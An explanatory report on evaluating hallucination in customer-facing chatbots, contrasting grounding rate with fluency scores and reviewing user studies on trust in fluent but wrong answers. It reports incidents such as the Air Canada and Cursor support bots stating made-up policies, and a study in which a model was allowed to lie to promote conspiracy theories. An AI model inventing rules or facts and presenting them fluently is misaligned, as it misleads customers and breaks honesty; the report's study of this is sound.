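# Measuring hallucination in deployed chatbots: grounding rate and fluency as evaluation targets

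## What hallucination, grounding and fluency mean in a chatbot's answer

A chatbot hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false or that its sources don't support. A statement is grounded when it is supported by a text that a reader can check. Fluency is how easy a text is to read and how correct its language is, and a chatbot can be fluent while getting the facts wrong. Companies' customer-facing chatbots have made such errors in public, and one case went before a tribunal.

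In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died in Ontario, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the reply, which told passengers who had already travelled that they could still apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to one of the airline's own web pages, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets and applied well within the 90 days. He emailed the airline throughout the winter, but it would not pay.

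Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot gave, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer has no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The airline never disclosed what kind of system the chatbot was, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. But the chatbot's reply was courteous and grammatical, and a reader had to open the linked page to find the error.

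The software company Anysphere had a similar failure in April 2025, this time certainly with an AI system. Users of Cursor, its coding assistant, were being logged out whenever they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that one of them wrote to support and was told by "Sam" that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email, as eWeek quotes it, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Unlike Air Canada's bot, which had contradicted a document, Sam supplied a rule where there was no document. A co-founder apologised on Reddit and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts, but by then users were reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

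### How a chatbot composes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, so they reflect what text usually looks like. Because no step checks the output against anything, a sentence about a refund window can read normally even if its number is wrong.

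A general-purpose model has probably never seen a particular shop's current returns policy, so operators place the company's documents in the text the model reads before it answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes the common arrangements: loading whole documents at the start of a session, searching for relevant snippets as questions arrive, or giving the model tools to fetch what it needs. Searching for snippets is called retrieval, and generating an answer with them is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model's next-token probabilities depend on the text it reads, so adding these passages makes an answer consistent with them more likely but does not guarantee one.

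Giving a model source text makes a correct answer more likely but not certain, so grounding failures still occur. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) reviews experiments in which models kept a wrong answer from training even when given a correct passage, and others in which they adopted a fluent but false passage. Roig tested 33 models on synthetic company documents, generated from a database so that the right answer to every question was known beforehand. Models that were very good at finding facts in the documents could still invent others. A shop whose bot has answered twenty ordinary questions correctly has therefore learned little about how it will handle a question the shop's pages don't cover.

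### Claims, evidence and verdicts

Most answers are partly right, so an evaluator needs to judge each claim separately. A claim is one statement that a person could check on its own. Perez gives the example of a sentence calling an area dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit. That sentence makes three claims, and checking them may give different results. The evaluator checks each claim against an evidence set, which may be the retrieved passages, a document the user supplied, the pages the answer cites, or the open web.

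A claim is judged supported if the evidence set states or implies it, contradicted if the evidence set conflicts with it, and not found if the evidence set neither supports nor conflicts with it. Contradicted and not-found claims are both unsupported.

Take an invented shop with a returns bot. The bot's evidence set is one short policy: "Returns within 30 days with a receipt. Refunds to the original payment method. Sale items are final." A customer asks how returns work. Answer A reads: "Happy to help! You can return an item within 90 days of purchase, as long as you have your receipt. We'll send the refund to your original payment method within five working days. Please note that sale items are final." Its five claims come out like this:

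| Claim in Answer A | What the policy contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns within 90 days | 30 days | Contradicted |
| A receipt is necessary | The same rule | Supported |
| Refunds go to the original payment method | The same rule | Supported |
| Refunds arrive within five working days | Nothing on timing | Not found |
| Sale items are final | The same rule | Supported |

Answer B reads: "Returns is 30 days. Receipt is need. Refund go on original payment method." All three of its claims are supported, but it leaves out the rule on sale items. A customer with a 60-day-old purchase would be much better off with Answer B, though few shops would want to publish it because its grammar is poor.

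Contradicted claims are easier to picture than unsupported ones, but they may be rarer. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write reports on the contents of two phones, then split the six reports into 612 claims. The reviewed evidence supported 424 claims, contradicted four, and neither supported nor contradicted another 163. Six reports are a small sample, and for one of the phones the models had permission to report no facts at all, as a deliberate stress test. Still, a checker that looked only for conflicts with the evidence would have missed nearly everything wrong with these reports. Of the 21 claims that fit none of these three categories, four were overstated or incomplete, and the researchers excluded the other 17.

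### Grounded is not the same as true

A claim is grounded if the bot's evidence set supports it, and factual if it is true, whatever the bot's sources contain. Grounded claims are usually factual because companies try to write accurate policies, but a claim can also be only grounded, only factual, or neither. The returns bot can produce all four combinations, given some assumptions about what the shop really does.

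| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Sale items are final": the policy contains the rule and the staff apply it | "Returns within 30 days", if the shop has since cut the window to 14 days and left the old page up |
| **Unsupported** | "Refunds arrive within five working days", if the shop does in fact pay that quickly | "Returns within 90 days" |

Deployed systems can give false answers whether or not those answers are grounded in a source. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article, examines the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a page about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship, naming himself the winner among technology journalists. A day later Google's summary ranked him first and cited the win, an answer that was grounded in his page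 but false. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him, but reported no record of his induction. That answer was false and also ungrounded, because the linked list contradicted it.

A claim can be true but ungrounded. Perez constructs an example in which a model, given only a brief of computed figures, writes about a district of central Paris and places the spot in the Marais. The brief never names the neighbourhood, but the name is right for the coordinates. Perez labels such a claim "recall", meaning correct knowledge from outside the evidence, and distinguishes it from hallucination. That seems fair for a conversation about Paris. It is more dangerous for a returns bot to recall what shops generally do, because the customer wants to know this shop's policy.

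The accuracy of answers and their support from linked sources can move in opposite directions. The startup Oumi ran a set of factual questions through Google's summaries in late 2025 and again in early 2026. According to the Miami Herald, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that their links did not completely support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi itself reported that 39% of the summaries in the later run were both correct and fully supported. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on every claim, so a correct answer with one unsupported remark beside it counted as not completely supported. Google objected that the questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. These objections cast more doubt on the percentages in each run than on the change between them, since both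 runs drew on the same question set.

### Rival meanings of "hallucination"

Part of the confusion about hallucination comes from the word's history. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, whether or not the passage was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source (the verdict "contradicted"), from extrinsic ones, which a reader cannot verify from the source (the verdict "not found"). As chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the word increasingly came to mean a false statement. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this newer sense, "plausible yet nonfactual content".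 *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, instead counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which these senses conflict. A model reads a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

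They propose that every evaluation declare its reference: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown against that reference, and an answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false. Declaring the reference is sound, but this definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations. With the shop's policy as the reference, the 90 days in Answer A is a hallucination, but the five working days is not, because the policy doesn't mention timing. Cursor's login rule might also have counted as unknown if the reference had been only the company's published help pages. For a support bot, it is safer to count all unsupported claims, both false and unknown. A hallucination rate means little unless its publisher states what was counted, out of what total, and against which evidence.

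### One measure with several names

The grounding rate is the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence set supports. It is three of five for Answer A and three of three for Answer B. No standards body has defined the term, and sources use other names for much the same idea. arc42, a documentation project for software architects, defines "groundedness" as the degree to which specified sources support an output. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing company question-answering systems, uses "faithfulness", which its instructions to an automatic judge define as "grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness". The same instructions tell the judge to mark common knowledge as supported even if no passage contains it, so the measure still depends a little on factual correctness. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) uses "claim support rate". Where the evidence consists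 of citations, the usual word is "attribution", and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) repeats the warning that a correct answer can carry citations that do not support it. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), on clinical summaries, treats attribution, groundedness and faithfulness as three views of one signal. However, it computes each differently and finds that they rise and fall together, which does not show that they are the same thing.

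Using one name for different measures is a worse problem for anyone comparing numbers than using different names for one measure. *VeriGraph* (2026), on data-analysis agents, defines "grounding rate" as the share of claims in the final answer that the system's own displayed evidence supports, and Das and colleagues also compute theirs from supported claims. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) report a verbatim-grounding rate of 59.45% for one way of prompting a small model, which is the share of the model's quotations that appear word for word in the accident report. They note that a genuine quotation may not support the point beside it. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, a vendor's page, gives a rate of 86.5% for commercial questions and 0.9% for informational ones. This rate appears to be the share of responses for which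 ChatGPT searched the web at all, so a response could count toward the 86.5% without containing any supported claim.

### Fluency

A fluency score rates how natural, grammatical and coherent a text is. *Understand Metrics*, a workshop page for a sample retail chatbot, separates fluency, the quality of individual sentences, from coherence, how well the sentences fit together. It scores each from 1 to 5, and gives groundedness and relevance to the question separate scores on the same scale. Microsoft's Foundry platform similarly groups fluency and coherence with its general-purpose evaluators, and groundedness with its evaluators for retrieval systems. One Foundry tool scores groundedness from 1 to 5, and another marks it as pass or fail.

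Answer A is more fluent by definitions like these. Its sentences are grammatical and follow one another naturally, while Answer B has a grammatical error in every sentence. A rater could score both answers for fluency without reading the returns policy.

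## How fluency scores work and why they miss unsupported claims

Developers grade a chatbot's writing with four main kinds of automatic score. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. ROUGE and BLEU count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore compares the two answers using numerical representations of their words. For the fourth kind, a language model reads the answer and rates it from 1 to 5. Only these ratings measure fluency directly, but developers have long used the others as general scores of quality. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists perplexity, ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore among the metrics for hallucination, but warns that they often align poorly with human judgments of hallucination.

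### Perplexity

To compute the perplexity of a finished text, an evaluator takes the probability that a language model gives to each token in it, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary grammatical text has a much lower perplexity than scrambled text, so perplexity is a reasonable guide to fluency. The returns bot's Answer B ("Receipt is need") would probably have a higher perplexity than a grammatically corrected version.

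Perplexity is a much worse guide to whether a number is right. Suppose a model scores the sentence "You can return items within 30 days with a receipt", with each of its ten words treated as one token. It gives "30" a probability of 0.3, "90" in the same position a probability of 0.1, and each of the other nine words 0.5. The sentence then has a perplexity of 2.10 with "30" and 2.35 with "90". This small gap comes from how often each number follows such words in the model's training text. It would be the same for a shop whose policy allowed 90 days, so the false sentence, with "30", would still get the better score.

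The gap also shrinks as answers get longer, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. In a 100-token answer, the same substitution would raise perplexity by about 1%. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a Transformer model can copy one endlessly long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity on them stays close to 1. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows got longer, the two perplexities converged, even though the model's chance of copying the second row correctly collapsed. One wrong token is diluted in the same way in a customer support answer, although the task is very different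 from copying digits.

Perplexity can also mislead a developer choosing between models, because it depends on both accuracy and confidence. The same researchers analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with constant confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of about 2.0. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident gets a better score, about 1.65, because lower perplexity is better and this model is less confident when it is wrong.

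Perplexity may still help identify wrong answers, since a model may be less certain of them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with two small open models on general-knowledge questions, using a separate model to mark the answers right or wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a right one about 73% of the time. With Mistral 7B the figure was 57%, where chance would give 50%. How much perplexity helps therefore depends heavily on the model. It is also less likely to help with a private returns policy that was not in the model's training text.

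A developer can make the probabilities more informative by giving the model the policy before it scores the answer. "90" should then become much less likely. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) builds a score on this idea. The score is the log-probability of a reply given both the document and the conversation, minus its log-probability given the conversation alone. A high score means that the document made the reply more likely. But this score measures grounding rather than fluency, and it works only because the document is an input.

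### Word overlap with a reference answer

Researchers created ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for machine translation. Both compare the machine's text with a reference, usually written in advance by a person. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words. Its usual score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts, which equals the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

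BLEU calculates the share of the answer's word sequences that appear in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the answer is too short. BLEU was designed to score a whole collection of translations, but developers also apply it to single sentences.

Suppose the shop's tester writes "You can return items within 30 days with a receipt" as the reference, and the bot gives one of two answers:

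| Score | "You can return items within 90 days with a receipt" (false) | "Keep your receipt and bring the goods back inside thirty days" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

Nine of the ten words in the false answer match the reference. The correct answer has eleven words, of which only "receipt" and "days" match, so its ROUGE-1 is 4/21. ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so replacing "30" with "90" lowers the score by the same amount as replacing "items" with "goods". It also treats "thirty" and "30" as different words.

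Longer answers can contain several errors and still score well. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert more and more factual errors into correct answers while keeping the text fluent. One question was from whom the United States won its independence. In the most heavily altered answer, the declaration dates from August 1781, Independence Day is "an unofficial event" and the colonies break free from Spanish rule. Its ROUGE-1 against the correct version is still about 0.82, because the two texts share 63 of their 76 or 77 words.

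A correct answer can also score badly because it is long. If a 100-word reply contained every word of a ten-word reference, its ROUGE-1 score would be 20/110, or 0.18. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were accurate. Researchers had been labelling answers that scored below 0.3 as hallucinations. If the returns bot greeted the customer and explained the policy carefully, its answer could fall below that cut-off even if it was correct.

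Word overlap remains popular mainly because it needs little computing power, according to *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025). It also gives the same result every time, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. It suits tasks where only a few wordings are acceptable, which is rarely true of customer conversations.

### Embedding similarity

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the paraphrase problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. The BERTScore metric deals with this by replacing each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the token and the words around it. Tokens that the model handles in similar ways have similar embeddings, so "foreign" and "imported"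 can match.

The calculation starts by comparing every token in the answer with every token in the reference, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Each reference token is paired with its closest match in the answer. The average of these similarities is the recall:

recall = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Here x is the reference, |x| is its number of tokens, and xᵢ and yⱼ are the embeddings of reference and answer tokens, scaled to length 1. Precision is the same calculation but starts from the answer's tokens, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

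BERTScore should score the "thirty days" paraphrase higher than ROUGE does, but there is little reason to expect it to detect the change from 30 to 90. The two numbers appear in the same kinds of sentence, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Even if their similarity were zero, nine perfect matches out of ten would still give a score of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare words more heavily, but it may not help here. It calculates rarity from the reference answers, and "30" may appear in many of a shop's references about returns.

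BERTScore's reputation comes from translation. When Zhang and colleagues used it to rank systems translating German into English, its correlation with human ratings was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. Those ratings covered overall translation quality, and averaging over many sentences hides mistakes in single ones, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the score can detect one wrong number in one answer.

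*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested embeddings on that harder task, using a related method that compares whole answers with their source documents. Sinha set a detector to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers and counted how many faithful answers it flagged by mistake. It flagged no faithful answers when the hallucinations were answers taken from other questions. But it flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval, a set of subtler errors written by ChatGPT, and 88% of them on RAGTruth, which contains errors from several models working from documents. A detector like this might catch the returns bot giving the opening hours in reply to a question about returns, but it would be of little use against a wrong deadline.

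Sinha also tested a small GPT-4o model as a judge on HaluEval. It caught 67% of the hallucinations and flagged 7% of the faithful answers. Because catching 67% is easier than catching 95%, Sinha estimated how the embeddings would perform at the lower rate and found that they would still flag about 78% of faithful answers. These results come from one independent researcher and only a few hundred examples per set, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

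### A model that rates fluency from 1 to 5

Many developers now use a language model to rate a chatbot's writing. Microsoft's documentation page *General purpose evaluators* covers two such judges, one for fluency and one for coherence, and describes both as measuring writing quality "independent of factual correctness". The fluency judge needs only the bot's response, while the coherence judge also receives the customer's question. Each returns a score from 1 to 5, and by default a 3 is a pass.

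*FluencyEvaluator.cs*, the source code of a fluency judge in a Microsoft programming library, shows the full procedure. The program accepts the whole conversation but copies only the bot's reply into the judge's prompt. The prompt defines fluency in terms of grammar, vocabulary, sentence complexity and readability, and describes five levels with two examples each. "Free time I. Go park. Not fun. Alone." is an example of level 1, and "I try to eat healthy food and exercise regularly by jogging" is an example of level 3. The judge is instructed to return brief reasoning, a short explanation and a whole-number score.

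The prompt does not include the shop's policy, so the judge cannot check the return deadline. "Within 30 days" and "within 90 days" are equally grammatical and easy to read, so they should get the same score. The coherence judge cannot check the deadline either, because a customer who asks how returns work does not mention it. A stronger model would not solve this, because it still would not receive the policy. Adding the policy to the prompt and asking whether it supports the answer would turn the fluency judge into a groundedness judge.

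### How closely the scores track human judgments

The returns example shows how these scores can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers have asked people to label answers as supported or unsupported, then checked how well the scores agree with the labels. The classic study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), used summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, four from neural networks of the time and one from the BBC's own journalists. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words that the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the machine summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked.

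ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.197 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, and BERTScore had one of 0.190, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was lower, at 0.162, for ROUGE-L, which the researchers reported as their measure of fluency. It was higher, at 0.431, for an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

One of the articles reports that the MP Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets his first name, his party and the event wrong. That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 45.7 out of 100, well above the system's average of 30.0. An accurate summary from another system scored 66.7, so ROUGE did rank the accurate summary higher. But a developer who saw only the 45.7 would have thought the false summary was one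 of the system's better ones.

The study slightly underrates ROUGE because the references were flawed too. Journalists wrote them as introductions to the articles, and 77% of them contained information that the article did not. A machine summary could therefore lose points for leaving out a detail that was missing from the article. A shop that writes its references carefully from its own policy should see a somewhat stronger relationship between ROUGE and factual support.

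Nandwani and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing replies directly with their source documents. They used a benchmark of 11,059 replies from dialogue systems, of which people had judged 23.3% to be fully supported. For each metric, they chose the cut-off that worked best on a separate set of examples. ROUGE-L then classified 76.0% of the test replies correctly, BLEU 75.7% and BERTScore 73.9%, all below the 76.7% they would have got by calling every reply unsupported. ROUGE-L did carry some information, since a supported reply scored higher than an unsupported one about 78% of the time. The researchers' own score, which compares a reply's probability with and without the document, classified 83.4% correctly.

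*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such results hold across many settings, and called the apparent success of some metrics a "mirage". The study covers six types of metric, four datasets and 37 language models. Its comparison with human labels used five collections of replies to questions and conversations. BERTScore, again computed against the source text, averaged 0.65 on a scale where the researchers put guessing at 0.50. It reached 0.83 on one collection but fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, on another. A gpt-4o-mini judge was the most reliable overall, but its average of 0.74 is not directly comparable because the researchers scored it on a different scale. They did not report the same comparison for ROUGE or BLEU.

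BERTScore's apparent accuracy came from collections in which most of the replies were hallucinated. On two of them, BERTScore at its best cut-off labelled every reply a hallucination, so it was right most of the time and agreed with better metrics without distinguishing hallucinated replies from the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues also noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. The gpt-4o-mini judge rated them well for this, but their BERTScore was low. A returns bot that says it can't find a rule on refund times could lose points in the same way, since its reply would have little in common with any text about refunds.

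The best evidence for word overlap comes from short factual questions. *The Illusion of Progress* compared several metrics with a gpt-4o-mini judge's labels on three sets of such questions. ROUGE scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 88% of the time for Llama and 83% for Mistral, ahead of both BERTScore and BLEU. When the reference is a name or a date, an answer that contains those words is usually right. But a support answer can match most of the reference's words and still get the one that matters wrong.

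The same paper also reports a much worse result for ROUGE. Three people checked each of 200 answers, and ROUGE's agreement with them was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for the judge. But the researchers had deliberately included many answers for which ROUGE and the judge gave different results. The comparison shows that the judge is more reliable in those cases, but 0.142 is not an estimate of how ROUGE performs on ordinary answers.

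More recent work has not shown these scores to be more reliable. Gharsallah and colleagues used their altered answers to test model judges and programs that check individual claims, but left out ROUGE and BERTScore. They do describe an earlier experiment, GO FIGURE (2021), which put increasing numbers of errors into summaries and ran ten metrics on the results. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

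### Why fluency still needs its own score

A shop should still care how its bot writes, because a reply can be grounded and still be badly written. Suppose the returns bot replied, "Within 30 days with a receipt. To the original payment method. Are final." Every fragment comes straight from the policy, so a checker might find nothing unsupported, but the customer wouldn't know what "are final" refers to. A bot could also repeat the same correct sentence five times and keep a perfect grounding rate.

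Pushing a system towards its sources can cause such problems. *FEQA* (2020), a study of machine summaries, found that summaries sharing fewer words with the source were more often unfaithful. The easiest way for a developer to raise a grounding rate may therefore be to make the bot copy. Nandwani and colleagues found a more direct conflict between grounding and fluency when they changed how a model picks its next token, favouring tokens that the document made more likely. The model sometimes picked words from the document that did not fit the sentence grammatically. To address this, they let the model choose only among tokens that were already probable, which amounts to a minimum standard of fluency.

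Fluency and grounding can fail separately, so each needs its own score. If a shop averaged them, a well-written false answer could score the same as a clumsy correct one. Developers can also use the separate scores to see what to repair, since bad grammar and a missing policy page have different causes.

Fluency may no longer distinguish one current model from another. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues described all the machine summaries of the Goldsmith article as fluent, including the false ones. In Microsoft's rubric, a score of 2 means frequent grammatical errors, which large models now rarely make in English, so most of their answers should score between 3 and 5. Those levels differ largely in style, and a 5 requires "sophisticated vocabulary" and complex sentences. One of the examples of a 5 is a long sentence about globalisation and the "homogenization of distinct cultural identities".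 A plain answer would be more useful to a customer who wants to return a kettle, but it might only score a 3.

Fluency probably varies more among small models, in languages with less training text, and in bots that assemble answers from templates. But Microsoft's fluency and coherence judges support only English, and the company warns that their scores may be less reliable for responses under about 20 tokens, which includes the ten-word sentence about returns. A shop can test whether the score is useful by rating a few hundred answers from each model it is considering. If nearly all of them get a 4, fluency can't help it choose. The score may still be worth recording once the bot is live, because a sudden drop could mean that replies are being cut off or coming out in the wrong language.

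## Why users and raters reward fluent answers that are wrong

Automatic fluency scores miss a wrong return deadline because their calculation doesn't use the returns policy, which a customer could look up. Operators already collect customers' opinions through thumbs-up buttons and satisfaction surveys, and developers collect votes on which of two answers is better. Using these ratings would be cheaper than checking each claim against the evidence, but wrong answers don't reliably get lower ratings. In experiments, people mark down errors they recognise, but they miss many others, and a fluent style can make up for the ones they catch.

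### Errors and fluency in a single rating

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared the effects of fluency and accuracy on how readers rate a chatbot. Readers rated conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* in which the bot wrote either fluently or curtly, with or without hallucinations. The researchers screened the readers with a quiz, presumably to ensure they knew the story well enough to notice mistakes. Users rated an eloquent bot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

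This tie doesn't mean that readers ignored the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers gave these average ratings out of 7:

| | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | 5 | 4 |
| **Curt** | 4 | 3 |

Here an error lowers the rating by one point and fluency raises it by one point, so the fluent, wrong bot ties with the curt, correct one. If errors did not affect the rating, the fluent bot would have scored 5 and beaten the curt one. The Radboud result therefore suggests that readers penalised hallucinations about as much as they rewarded good writing. A developer who saw only an average of 4 could not tell which bot had received it.

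A shop's customers are less able to spot a chatbot's mistakes than people who know the book. Most of them ask about returns because they don't know the rule, so they have no reason to give a lower rating to a reply with the wrong deadline, but they can still appreciate one that is well written.

### Chatty bots and people who don't check

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested how a bot's manner affects people's trust in false health information. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, but its replies were scripted. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article).

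Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a study in which participants used one of two versions of an assistant. The chatty version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The other version did none of this. People who used the chatty version found its false information more credible.

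Liao and Sundar attribute the difference to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. The chatty style weakened this assumption, so people trusted the bot more, even though they were no more likely to assume that machines are accurate and objective.

The researchers also varied whether and how participants could check the information. One group had no way to check it. A second saw only a cue, which McVerry describes as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect and Век describes as a "verify" button that did not work. A third had to press a working button before going on, and a fourth could press it or skip it. The cue alone made almost no difference to trust, and only people who pressed the working button trusted the bot less.

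People who chose to check may have been more doubtful from the start. The compulsory check is better evidence that checking lowers trust, because the researchers decided who had to do it. But the bot gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking helps people separate true answers from false ones or just makes them warier of both. Nor can it show whether a chatty tone makes people worse at telling the two apart. People might also have trusted a chatty bot more if it was always right, and that trust would have been justified.

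Only 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to press the button did so, according to Век. A shop's customer who wants to check a support answer usually has to open the policy, find the right line and compare it with the reply. That is more work than pressing a button, so the share who check is probably lower. A thumbs-up from a customer who hasn't checked is weak evidence that the answer was right.

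Whether people check answers also depends on who they are. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, even though they had fact-checking tools. A warm manner made users agree more often with incorrect answers. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that US adults' own characteristics mattered most to how credible they found ChatGPT's replies about climate claims. Younger people, those who already knew ChatGPT and those who accepted the scientific consensus found the replies more credible. After Wang accounted for these differences, replies with a more positive tone and richer wording still seemed more credible. The approval rate for a shop's chatbot could therefore rise after an advertising campaign simply because the campaign brought in different users.

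Asking customers how sure they are would not solve the problem. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report, covers five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants. People answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With advice from an AI that was consistently wrong, they gave correct answers a third as often and felt more than twice as confident. Few people remember such details, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. A customer asking about a returns policy for the first time is in the same position.

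### Answers that people would rather hear

Users may also prefer a false answer because of its content. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards.

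The two models differed in more than accuracy. A model that debunks a theory has to disagree with someone who half believes it, which may be why it seemed less collaborative. Support bots have the same problem, since correct answers are often unwelcome. A customer with a 60-day-old purchase would like to hear that returns are open for 90 days, as the returns bot wrongly said in Answer A, and may press thumbs-down when a bot correctly gives the limit as 30 days.

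Costello and colleagues made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories by telling it to give only accurate information. This worked better than relying on users to resist the model's claims.

### Ratings of search chatbots in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit of commercial products, found a similar conflict between usefulness and support from cited sources. In February and March 2023, the researchers collected answers to 1,450 queries from each of four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human annotators rated how fluent and how "helpful and informative" each answer was on a five-point scale, and compared its sentences with the web pages it cited.

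The answers generally got high ratings for fluency and usefulness, but the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. This second measure, citation precision, had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived usefulness, meaning that answers with more accurate citations tended to seem less useful.

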